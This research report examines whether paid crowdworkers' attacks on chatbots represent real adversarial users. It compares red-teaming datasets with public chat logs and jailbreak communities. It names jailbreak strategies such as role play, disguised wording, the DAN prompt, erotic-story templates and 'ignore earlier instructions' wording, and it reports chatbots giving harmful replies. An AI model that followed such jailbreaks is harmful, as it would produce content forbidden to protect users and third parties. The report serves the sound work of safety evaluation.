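# How well paid crowdworkers' attacks on chatbots represent real adversarial users

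## How paid attack collection works and what "representative" means

Companies that build chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime or for abuse aimed at a group of people. Some users try to get those requests answered anyway, and a prompt or conversation written for that purpose is called a jailbreak. Developers also pay people to attack their chatbots. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures, either on the developer's behalf or with the developer's permission. Many of these paid attackers are crowdworkers, who take on tasks through an online labour platform and usually have no training in attacking AI.

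Developers train the chatbot on the attacks so that it resists similar ones later, and they count how many attacks succeed to measure how safe it is. Both uses assume that the paid attacks resemble the ones real users will make. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked people to goad chatbots into offensive replies, and likened the task to attacks that "can actually happen in practice during deployment". How well paid attacks represent real ones depends on which real attackers one has in mind and what the developer wants the data for.

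### The steps of collection

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in detail how they collected attacks at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and listed a few example topics, but let them choose their own methods. Workers had to keep to one topic per attack, avoid obvious profanity and briefly describe their plan before starting.

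Each worker then talked to a target model, the version of the chatbot under attack. The researchers assigned the versions at random and did not tell workers which one they faced. After every message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end of each, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each paid task consisted of five conversations.

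A worker's choice between two replies also serves as a label of which is more harmful. Nobody defined "harmful" for the workers, so their choices became the definition. The researchers later had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attacker's success again. The reviewers' agreement was weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they reached 0.32, or 0.49 once the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Even a simple count of successful attacks is therefore less reliable than it looks.

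Ganguli and colleagues then trained a second model on the workers' choices to score replies, with lower scores for more harmful ones. Workers also attacked two versions of the chatbot that used these scores. One drafted sixteen replies at a time and showed only the two that scored best. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model until its replies earn higher scores.

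A developer can collect attacks in rounds, retraining the chatbot on each batch before sending workers to attack the new version. Before today's chatbots, researchers used the same method on filters for abusive language and called it "build it, break it, fix it". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises and found that some organisations stopped after one round, while others used early results to decide where to look next.

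### Topic, strategy and goal

Every attack has a topic, a strategy and a goal. The topic is the subject of the forbidden content, such as drugs or hate speech. The strategy is how the attacker tries to get past the chatbot's refusal, such as by asking it to play a villain or disguising the wording of the request. The goal is what the attacker wants from the attack.

Attacks on the same topic can easily differ in strategy and goal. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the winter of 2022–23. Interviewees mentioned one game in which they tried to get a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine. The topic of that attack is drugs, and the goal is to win a game. The strategy could be anything from a blunt question to an elaborate piece of fiction. Someone who wanted to make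 the drug would have the same topic and perhaps the same strategy, but a different goal.

The distinction between topic and method matters because the labels on paid attacks often record topics. Reviewers in the Anthropic study chose from a list of 20 topic tags. Two sets of attacks can match perfectly on such tags and share almost no methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally separates a base prompt *P*, which is the harmful request in its plain form, from a transformation τ, which turns it into the prompt the attacker sends, τ(*P*). The paper calls *P* the attack's "goal", which is closer to what this report calls its topic. If τ changes nothing, the attack is a direct request.

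Changing τ while holding the request fixed can greatly change the outcome. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to reword harmful queries and found that some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A chatbot's past answers on a topic are therefore a poor guide to how it will answer the next person who asks about that topic in different words.

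### The real attackers

An adversarial user is anyone who tries to make a deployed chatbot produce what its rules forbid. Many people fit this definition, most of them ordinary users. In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least weekly for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Over a quarter said they had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give. Entertainment, testing the system's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives. One respondent needed a gory scene for a book, and another thought the chatbot had misread the request.

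So the survey includes two groups that a paid sample might represent: people who provoke a bot for fun, and people who want one answer the bot refused to give and would have been happy to get it by asking. The survey relies on respondents' memory, and Grosse and Ebert did not collect the prompts, so it gives the size of these groups but not their strategies.

Hobbyist jailbreakers are a smaller and more skilled group. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about what the models might do. They shared methods on Twitter, Reddit and private chat servers, and most spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on a single attack. They said they meant no harm, but the researchers acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to a crime. The researchers also recruited from the most visible posters,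 so the sample leaves out people who jailbreak models without posting about it.

Criminals also use AI in ways that differ greatly from a crowdworker's four-turn chat. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of the account holders had sought help developing malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs programs. The paper sorts the accounts by steps of a cyberattack, so it gives much more evidence about what criminals wanted than about how they got past refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of users, including suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors, fraudsters and politically motivated individuals, but the company chose those cases as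 the most notable it had found and describes them as untypical. Neither source can show how common each kind of criminal use is overall.

A crowdworker's session probably resembles provocation for fun more than anything else on this list, since any bad reply counts as a success. When the chatbot refuses, a crowdworker can switch to an easier subject, unlike someone who needs one particular answer. Feffer and colleagues report that crowds short of time concentrated on risk areas where attacks easily succeeded.

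### Coverage, proportionality and difficulty

"Representative" can mean at least three things here, and a set of paid attacks may pass one test while failing another.

Coverage is the share of real attacks whose strategy appears at least once in the paid set. If role play accounts for 40% of real attacks and no worker tried it, coverage is at most 60%. Coverage also depends on how finely one divides strategies. Inie and colleagues counted 12 strategies and 35 narrower techniques in their interviews, and the same paid set would usually have lower coverage when measured by technique.

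Proportionality is how closely the frequencies of strategies in the paid set match those in real use. A set that includes every known strategy has full coverage, but it can still be badly out of proportion if nine in ten of its attacks are direct requests and the share in real use is much lower.

Difficulty is how hard attacks using the same strategy are for the chatbot to resist, and paid attacks may differ from real ones in this respect. A crowdworker's two-minute role play and one that hobbyists have refined for weeks use the same strategy, but the chatbot may fail on them at very different rates. The collection procedure can also change how difficult the attacks appear. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a message 10% of the time, a worker who sees two independent replies, as in the Anthropic study, has a 19% chance of getting at least one that is harmful. More attempts increase the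 effect. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts replies, conversations or people who eventually got what they wanted.

Which of these tests matters depends on the use. To prove that a failure is possible, a developer needs only one successful attack, which doesn't have to be representative in any sense. Training needs coverage, because a developer can repeat or commission more examples of a rare strategy but has nothing to train on if nobody tried it. Coverage is a minimum, since a single example satisfies the definition but may well be too few to teach the model anything. Ganguli and colleagues found a gap in coverage when they tested informally inside the company. They could get harmful output by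 asking the model to role-play a malevolent character, and they report that the dataset they released lacks successful attack types of this kind.

Estimating how often a chatbot will fail also requires proportionality. Software engineers have long separated estimating failure rates from finding faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults and deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in actual use. In a classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. A tester who only counted faults would rank removing a hundred of these, which would prevent 0.02 failures a year, above removing one fault that causes a failure every five years,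 which would prevent 0.2.

For chatbots, the best evidence on this point comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They tried to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. One method tested the new model on prompts picked because they had caused misbehaviour before. The other replayed an even sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Where the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hand-picked prompts predicted the direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and the even sample 92%. The study covers ordinary traffic as well as attacks, and it involves no crowdworkers. But the hand-picked prompts came from real users, and their authentic wording did not make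 up for the skewed selection.

### The failure rate in use

The arithmetic behind this is short. Reliability engineers describe how people use a system by its operational profile, a list of the possible inputs with the probability of each; *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) traces the notion to work by Musa in 1993. In the simplest case, which Zhao sets out, the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the system fails. Grouping the inputs by strategy gives:

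*failure rate in use = sum over strategies of (share of real attacks) × (failure rate on that strategy)*

Take a chatbot that faces three strategies. All the figures below are invented.

| Strategy | Failure rate | Share of paid attacks | Adds to paid estimate | Share of real attacks | Adds to real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points | 40% | 0.8 points |
| Role play | 10% | 8% | 0.8 points | 40% | 4.0 points |
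| Disguised wording | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points | 20% | 6.0 points |
| Total | | 100% | **3.2%** | 100% | **10.8%** |

The chatbot and its failure rate on each strategy are the same in both halves of the table, and the paid set covers every strategy. The paid set still understates the overall failure rate by a factor of more than three, purely because workers mostly asked directly. A different population of attackers would produce a different overall rate, so a chatbot's failure rate is undefined until someone specifies whose attacks it refers to. Chouldechova and colleagues make specifying the attackers a condition of comparing attack success rates.

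If the real shares are known, say from chat logs, the estimate can be corrected by weighting each paid attack by its strategy's share of real attacks divided by its share of paid attacks. Out of 1,000 paid attacks, 900 are direct requests with 18 failures, 80 are role play with 8, and 20 use disguised wording with 6. The weights are 0.44, 5 and 10. The weighted failures come to 8, 40 and 60, which is 108 in 1,000, or 10.8%. The corrected estimate is less precise because more than half of the weighted failures come from only 20 attacks, and one failure more or fewer among them changes the total by a percentage point.

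Reweighting works only for strategies that someone tried. Suppose no worker had used disguised wording. Its weight would be 20% divided by zero, and its 6 points could not be recovered. An analyst who knew the real shares could calculate that the other two strategies contribute 4.8 points and that the total lies between 4.8%, if disguised wording never works, and 24.8%, if it always does. The range is 20 points wide because the paid set misses 20% of real attacks. An analyst who did not know the strategy existed would rescale the other two to make up 100% and report 6.0%, with nothing in the data to suggest a problem. More generally, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, states that open-ended red teaming yields no estimate of prevalence "without a sampling model", meaning an account of how the tested attacks relate to the real ones.

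Training on the same incomplete set of attacks would make the error worse. The training might remove every failure on direct requests and role play but have no effect on disguised wording. If so, a test on more paid attacks of the same kind would show a failure rate of zero, while the rate in actual use would be 6%.

The estimate can be wrong even when the paid set contains every strategy and the weights are right, because real users' attacks may succeed more or less often than crowdworkers' attacks that use the same strategy. If real users' disguised requests succeeded 45% of the time and crowdworkers' only 30%, the true rate would be 13.8%, but the reweighted estimate would stay at 10.8%. Better weights cannot correct this error, so researchers have to test the chatbot on disguised requests that real users wrote.

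## What paid workers write when told to attack a chatbot

Researchers at Facebook published one of the two best-known collections of crowdworkers' attacks in 2020, and researchers at Anthropic published the other in 2022. Both teams had their workers attack chatbots far weaker than today's, which considerably affected what the workers wrote.

### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

Xu and colleagues at Facebook built the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset by having workers goad bots in conversation. Each conversation ran to 14 turns. After every reply, the worker marked it as safe or guessed what share of the population would find it unsafe, and three other workers later checked the labels. The dataset holds 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

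A separate group of workers sorted the offensive messages into four types: hate speech, personal attacks, profanity, and other offensive messages. Hate speech and the "other" type were the most common, probably because both can be expressed without obvious abuse. In over 42% of the conversations, the worker wrote at least three unsafe messages or probing questions. In 16%, the worker wrote nothing that counted as offensive.

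The examples in Xu and colleagues' paper are mostly provocation. One worker tells the bot that old people are gross, another says that women belong in the home, and a third asks whether it has a least favourite country. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of inoffensive ones. The researchers note that their bots frequently copied what the other speaker had said and tended to agree with it.

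About two-thirds of the bot replies came from versions with some protection, either a filter or training that made the bot change the subject when the conversation turned offensive. The unprotected bot gave offensive replies 29% of the time, and the best-protected version 10%. Workers made the same kind of attack on every version, because their task was to make the bot say something offensive. The labels have no category for someone who wants instructions for a crime. As a sample of real attackers, the dataset can at most represent people who provoke a bot to see what it will say.

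Xu and colleagues assumed that such attacks resemble those on deployed bots, but they didn't test this by comparing them with real users' logs. They argue that their test conversations take place between a person and a bot, while the older datasets contained single messages written by people to people. They also trained a filter on the new data and scored it by a measure that combines how many offensive messages a filter catches with how few false alarms it raises. Their filter scored 80.8 out of 100 on the new test conversations, and the next best scored 61.5. They acknowledge that their filter had an advantage because its training data was closely related to the test data.

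Xu and colleagues steered their workers away from profanity because existing filters caught it. That is a sensible way to collect training data for a better filter, but the dataset probably contains too little of the crude abuse that real users send. Hill, Ford and Farreras found in 2015 that people used almost thirty times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with other people.

Other researchers soon used the dataset as a substitute for real attackers. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) describes a test for the kind of attack that hit Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it produced offensive posts. The test uses 180 examples from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Some models gave fewer unsafe replies to these than to ordinary offensive messages. The paper attributes this to the workers' subtler wording, which caused either the model to miss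 the point or the automatic tools to miss the offence in its reply. A low failure rate on such a test can therefore mean the bot was too simple to understand the attack.

### The topics in the Anthropic dataset

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their workers probably had few public jailbreaks to copy. The workers chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their personal tolerance for upsetting material.

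The researchers used the largest chatbot's internal representation of each conversation to place similar conversations close together on a two-dimensional map, then labelled the clusters by hand. Some clusters were predictable, such as attempts to elicit discriminatory remarks or advice on committing violence. Another contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information, such as home addresses. There were also small clusters about animal abuse and misinformation. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language.

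Reviewers also tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, and the results were similar. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Of these, non-violent unethical behaviour had the highest success rate, perhaps because such attacks are subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were much rarer. This may be partly because workers could avoid subjects that upset them, which is one reason not to use the tag counts to predict what real users will ask. Reviewers often chose the tag "Other", so many attacks fell outside the list of 20 topics.

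An outside audit shows how loosely some workers interpreted the job. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined Helpful and Harmless, a closely related Anthropic dataset for which crowdworkers also tried to elicit harmful replies without being given a definition of harm. The audit grouped the attacks into ten topics. Nine were predictable, such as racist language, theft, drugs and harmful pranks. The tenth, "irrelevant", was for prompts that would not lead any model to produce something harmful. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the bot would write with alphabet soup. Others asked about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset does not record severity, so a developer who counts attacks gives irrelevant questions the same weight as questions about violent crime.

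### What counted as success

Workers in the 2022 study rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Their ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, with more at "not successful" than at "very successful". Other people often disagreed with these ratings. Even when the three later reviewers were compared only with one another, on a simple success-or-failure scale, their agreement was no higher than 0.55 out of a possible 1. Ganguli and colleagues describe the overall agreement as poor to fair.

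Some attacks need an expert to judge whether they succeeded. A worker who asks for bomb-making instructions and receives a confident list of steps may not know whether they would work, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know which workers had the relevant knowledge. The 35% is therefore best read as the share of attempts that satisfied the attacker, and a crowdworker who had no plan to use a recipe could be satisfied with one that was fluent but useless.

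### What the workers did not try

Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that tried to exploit the chatbots' ability to write programs, even though the chatbots had been trained partly on Python code. They could have suggested such attacks in the instructions but said less to encourage creativity. They also thought that domain experts might have produced some. The dataset therefore contains no requests for malware, which some of the people whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2025 and 2026 were seeking.

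The crowdworkers did not use the role-play strategy that Anthropic's own staff discovered. They may not have needed elaborate attacks, rather than lacking the imagination or skill for them. The number of attempts against each type of chatbot makes this explanation plausible.

| Target model | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model, shown one example conversation | 5,152 | 13% |
| Language model shown 14 examples of good behaviour | 21,957 | 56% |
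| Model that drafts sixteen replies and shows the two that score as least harmful | 3,981 | 10% |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | 7,871 | 20% |
| Total | 38,961 | 100% |

The first two rows account for 27,109 attempts, or about 70% of the dataset. For safety, these chatbots had at most a prompt or training to behave as if the prompt were there. Workers reported about as much success with the prompt as without it. The researchers deliberately directed nearly half of all attempts, 17,739, at the largest prompted model because they needed those conversations to train the model that scores replies. Only about a fifth of attempts targeted the RLHF models, which are the closest in the dataset to the chatbots that companies later released.

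Workers often met little resistance. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 replies from Helpful and Harmless that workers had picked as the less harmful of two. Even so, 43.7% of these preferred replies were harmful, because they either answered the request or expressed a harmful opinion. In another 44.5%, the chatbot merely failed, for instance by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. It refused for safety reasons, or explained what was wrong with the request, in only 11.8%. A worker who can get two harmful replies by asking directly has no reason to disguise the request.

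Weak targets are probably not the whole explanation, though. Anthropic's staff used role play to get an RLHF model to misbehave, and the workers made 7,871 attacks on RLHF models, more than all the conversations in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. So thousands of attempts faced a chatbot on which role play worked. Workers who had learned on the easier versions that blunt questions worked, and who could not tell when the version had changed, may have given up on a harder one before trying anything else.

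The public data record the target model and an anonymous worker number for every attack, so a researcher could compare what the same person wrote to a weak chatbot and to a stronger one. This would partly test whether workers became more inventive when they met refusals. If they did, the dataset's overall mix of strategies would reflect Anthropic's choice of targets more than the limits of crowdworkers.

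### How researchers use these datasets now

Both datasets have stayed in use longer than the chatbots they targeted. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists Bot-Adversarial Dialogue among the safety data for a research competition. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, developers had used Helpful and Harmless to train more than 200 models by the time of their audit. Of the 100 influential papers they surveyed that cite the work introducing Helpful and Harmless, fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare methods of training on human preferences, or mentioned it as background. Whether the attacks resemble real ones hardly matters for comparing training methods.

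*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) describes a test of chatbot defences built from the opening messages of Anthropic conversations that ranked in the top 5% by harmlessness score. The test leaves out everything the attacker did after the first message. The choice of conversations is also odd, because a high score on Anthropic's scale means that the chatbot behaved well. If the researchers used the scale as published, they picked openings from attacks that had mostly failed.

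Interviews give some idea of why people reuse old data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or work with red-teaming datasets. Ten had reused existing datasets and twelve had made their own, but the researchers deliberately invited similar numbers of both, so the split doesn't show how common reuse is. The sample also leans towards universities, with 15 PhD students and only three people from industry.

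Some interviewees reused a dataset because little else was available when they started, and another wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used the same one. The interviewees mainly named newer collections of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench. One said most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another, and another found the same repetition in AdvBench, so a large dataset can contain far fewer distinct attacks than its size suggests.

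Reuse also passes on old definitions of harm. One interviewee, who judged chatbots' replies with a classifier based on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, said the project had inherited its definition of toxicity from the 2020 paper. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that practitioners rarely challenged such definitions after adopting them. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners worked only with single prompts, which cannot represent an attack that builds up over several messages.

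### Newer attacks by people

Developers now have automated alternatives to human attackers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. They searched for "automated red-teaming" by name, which may have inflated the automated count. Even automated attacks can begin with words written for crowdworkers. For their experiments, the researchers adapted the Facebook and Anthropic instructions, along with three newer sets, for an AI attacker.

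Researchers collected the newer human datasets differently from the older ones. The workers' strategies may also differ, but this is harder to establish because the targets, instructions and labels all changed too.

*STAR* (2024) describes 8,360 conversations that 225 recruited red teamers held with a company's proprietary model in January 2024. These conversations averaged 16.4 turns, while most of the Anthropic conversations had one to four. A program generated each person's instructions by combining randomly chosen elements, such as a rule for the chatbot to break and sometimes a demographic group to target. Random assignment keeps workers from drifting towards their favourite subjects, so it can fill gaps in topic coverage. But the frequency of each topic then reflects the researchers' design, so it is not evidence of what attackers would choose.

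The longer conversations give a worker room to approach a forbidden subject gradually. But the researchers encouraged 10 to 15 turns, so the length may reflect their instructions more than a change in how people attack. A smaller dataset with short conversations also suggests this. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations averaging 2.95 attacking messages, about as short as the Anthropic ones. The comparison is imperfect because the students had more relevant education than a typical crowdworker and their organisers assigned them broad areas to attack. Unlike the older two datasets, this one has each conversation labelled by attack technique, so researchers can use it to study strategy directly.

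The hardest targets appear in *IH-Challenge* (2026), which tests whether a model keeps to higher-priority instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. The researchers offered bounties to 127 remote workers in the United States and asked them to keep refining their attacks. The workers succeeded on 36% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Anthropic's workers reported almost the same rate in 2022, but the attacks on GPT-5-Mini took far more effort. Workers averaged about 33 attempts per task, and only 1.5% of attempts succeeded. Against a version called GPT-5-Mini-R, they averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 12% of tasks.

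The two success rates measure different things, since a 2022 worker decided what counted as bad behaviour and a 2026 worker had to make the model violate a particular instruction. The rates also don't show which strategies the 2026 workers used. They do show that paid workers will persist through dozens of failures when the task requires it and a bounty is offered. The attacks that result have been selected through repeated trial and error, which is true of few attacks in the 2022 dataset.

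## What adversarial users write in chat logs and jailbreak communities

Unlike crowdworkers, who attack the chatbot researchers give them and stop when the task ends, real adversarial users choose which chatbot to attack, why to attack it and when to give up. Companies hold nearly all of what these users write, so outside researchers mostly work with jailbreaks posted online and logs from a few free services whose users agreed to have their conversations published.

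### Two public collections of chat logs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 language models. They collected the conversations between April and August 2023 on a free website that required no registration. Visitors could talk to one model, or put the same question to two anonymous models and say which answered better. The researchers published a ranking of the models to keep people interested. Visitors allowed the researchers to release their conversations when they accepted the terms of use.

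For the second collection, WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. They did this on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Users had to accept a consent statement and then confirm their agreement to publication in a second window. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. They recorded the time, browser and approximate location along with the text, and released the addresses only in scrambled form. A researcher can therefore often guess which conversations came from the same person, which LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't allow.

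Neither group of users is typical. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. Zhao and colleagues think most of their users worked in or around IT, and some came from Reddit forums where people had posted the link. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts.

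Asking for consent probably skews the logs in the other direction. Someone planning a fraud has little reason to use a chatbot after being told the conversation will be published, especially when other chatbots are available, while an anonymous user who wants an erotic story has much less to lose. The logs therefore probably contain a larger share of sexual and playful material, and a smaller share of crime, than the large companies see.

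The logs are also old. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge, irregular spikes in the later traffic, much of which did not look like conversation. The study excluded everything from September 2024 onwards.

### Finding the attacks

These logs don't record whether a user was attacking the chatbot, so researchers have to infer it from the text. Zheng and colleagues ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags sexual, violent, hateful, harassing and self-harm content. It flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. Of these, 62% contained sexual content and 39% contained harassment, with some containing both.

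A conversation then counted as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged anything the user wrote, and as a success if it flagged anything the model wrote. Under this loose definition, someone who asks an unprotected model for an erotic story, without any trick, is a successful jailbreaker. The definition probably misses a user who politely talks a model into writing malware, because the tool has no category for crime.

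The counts are still useful for comparing what users sent to different models. Llama-2-13B-chat, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, and Vicuna-33B, which had no such training, each received about 30,000 conversations. The tool flagged users' messages in 3% of the conversations with the Llama model and 23% of those with Vicuna-33B. It flagged the model's replies in 53 conversations with the Llama model and 6,721 with Vicuna-33B, and nearly all of Vicuna-33B's flagged replies were sexual. Users who wanted erotica had probably learned which model would write it. However, Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates, so a few busy users or an automated script could account for part of the difference.

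In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) looked at this more closely in the 777,453 English conversations. The rate of harassment varied far more between models in users' first messages than in later ones. Users write their first message before the model replies, so the model's behaviour in the conversation can't explain this variation. It must come largely from who chose which model, or from what people wrote because they knew which model they had. Paid collection removes this choice. The researchers at Anthropic assigned chatbots at random, which makes comparisons between chatbots fair but doesn't capture the tendency of real users to choose chatbots they expect to attack successfully.

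Zeng and colleagues also searched for set phrases, including insults, threats and typical jailbreak wording such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The moderation tool had flagged only 10% of the messages they found for harassment or hate, which makes sense because a jailbreak can be polite. They then had a language model judge 223 messages that the tool had flagged for harassment or hate but the phrase search had missed. It labelled only 8% of them as hostile to the chatbot itself. Most asked the chatbot to produce something offensive, such as a racist joke. These requests matter more than the insults for judging how well paid attacks represent real ones, because a person who calls a chatbot stupid isn't necessarily trying to make it break a rule.

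The search found jailbreak wording in 6,403 messages, about 0.4% of all user messages. Only 2,199 of the texts were different, and one template accounted for 191 messages. Commands, demands and false claims of authority, a group that includes the jailbreaks, were about twice as common in the first message of a conversation as in the second. Insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. Many jailbreakers therefore seem to paste in a text they prepared or copied beforehand.

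Some of this repetition comes from how Zeng and colleagues searched. They built their list of jailbreak phrases partly from prompts that other researchers had already collected online, so the search would mostly find stock prompts and usually miss an original jailbreak written in ordinary language. When they checked 29 messages that neither tool had flagged, they found four attacks, so the true number of attacks could be considerably higher.

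### What people wanted from WildChat

Zhao and colleagues also found that many jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating on social media. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total. Three of the seven have names that indicate erotic content, and these three account for about two-thirds of the uses.

The most frequently used prompt sets up an interactive erotic story. It appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, who sent it about 18 times each on average. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which tells the chatbot to play an AI without rules, was sent by 531 users, about four times each on average. Users of the erotic story prompt had found something that worked and kept returning to it, while many DAN users may have been curious about a famous trick.

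The erotic prompt succeeded 62% of the time and DAN 16%, but these figures are hard to compare. The researchers counted a success whenever either of two automatic tools flagged the reply as toxic. Such tools easily detect explicit sex but can miss a calmly written answer to a dangerous question, so DAN may have worked more than 16% of the time.

Sexual content dominates the flagged messages in WildChat even more than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The moderation tool flagged 6% of users' messages in WildChat, and 88.5% of those were sexual. None of the five most common topics in the Anthropic crowdworkers' attacks was sexual. One reason is surely that erotica is useful to the person who asks for it, while a crowdworker is paid the same for any harmful reply and may not want to write about sex for a research project. A developer who used the paid attacks to predict what people would try to get from a free,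 anonymous chatbot would have got the main topic wrong.

### Abuse of earlier chatbots

People talked to bots about sex long before ChatGPT. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) describes a keyword search of 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States. About 5% of the material included abuse, most of it sexually explicit. Earlier studies reported 11% and 30%, but they used different bots and counting methods, so these figures don't show a decline.

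*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) compared abuse of three systems: a voice bot that competed in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a Facebook Messenger assistant that sold carbon offsets, and an online version of ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Gender studies students labelled 6,837 examples. The most common types of abuse were sexual harassment (40%), sexism (19%) and attacks on the bot's intelligence (12%). The bot with a female name and voice received significantly more sexual and sexist abuse than the other two.

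The abuse targeted the bot itself in 92% of cases. Hate speech is common in Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, but here attacks on people's sexual orientation, disability or origin made up less than 1% of the labels. Facebook's workers were trying to make the bot say something bad, while much of the abuse of deployed bots had no such purpose.

The percentages depend on how the researchers chose their examples. For two of the systems, they used lists of swear words and hateful terms to find conversations likely to contain abuse. They labelled everything from the carbon-offset bot, and only 6.7% of the labels were abusive. That bot also told users that it recorded conversations for research, and Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that people may be less abusive when they know this. If so, anonymity seems to have outweighed that effect in WildChat, where users consented twice and still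 wrote a great deal of explicit material.

The best comparison with crowdworkers comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) mentions limited advertising to attract the first users, so the audience was probably broader than the hobbyists on the LMSYS site. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first fifteen weeks. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met this threshold, which they admit is fairly arbitrary.

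The adversarial conversations were slightly longer than the others, at about 25 messages from both sides compared with 22. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample judged 23% of the human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others. The bot's messages were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in the others. Figures in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), which used an early sample from the same deployment, imply that about 13% of all human messages were rude or inappropriate.

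Paid workers in 2020 got offensive replies 10% of the time even from the best-protected of Facebook's bots. BlenderBot 3 was a newer and much larger model, and the researchers used different labels, so the difference can't all be attributed to the attackers. But people paid to provoke a bot plausibly do so more consistently than people amusing themselves.

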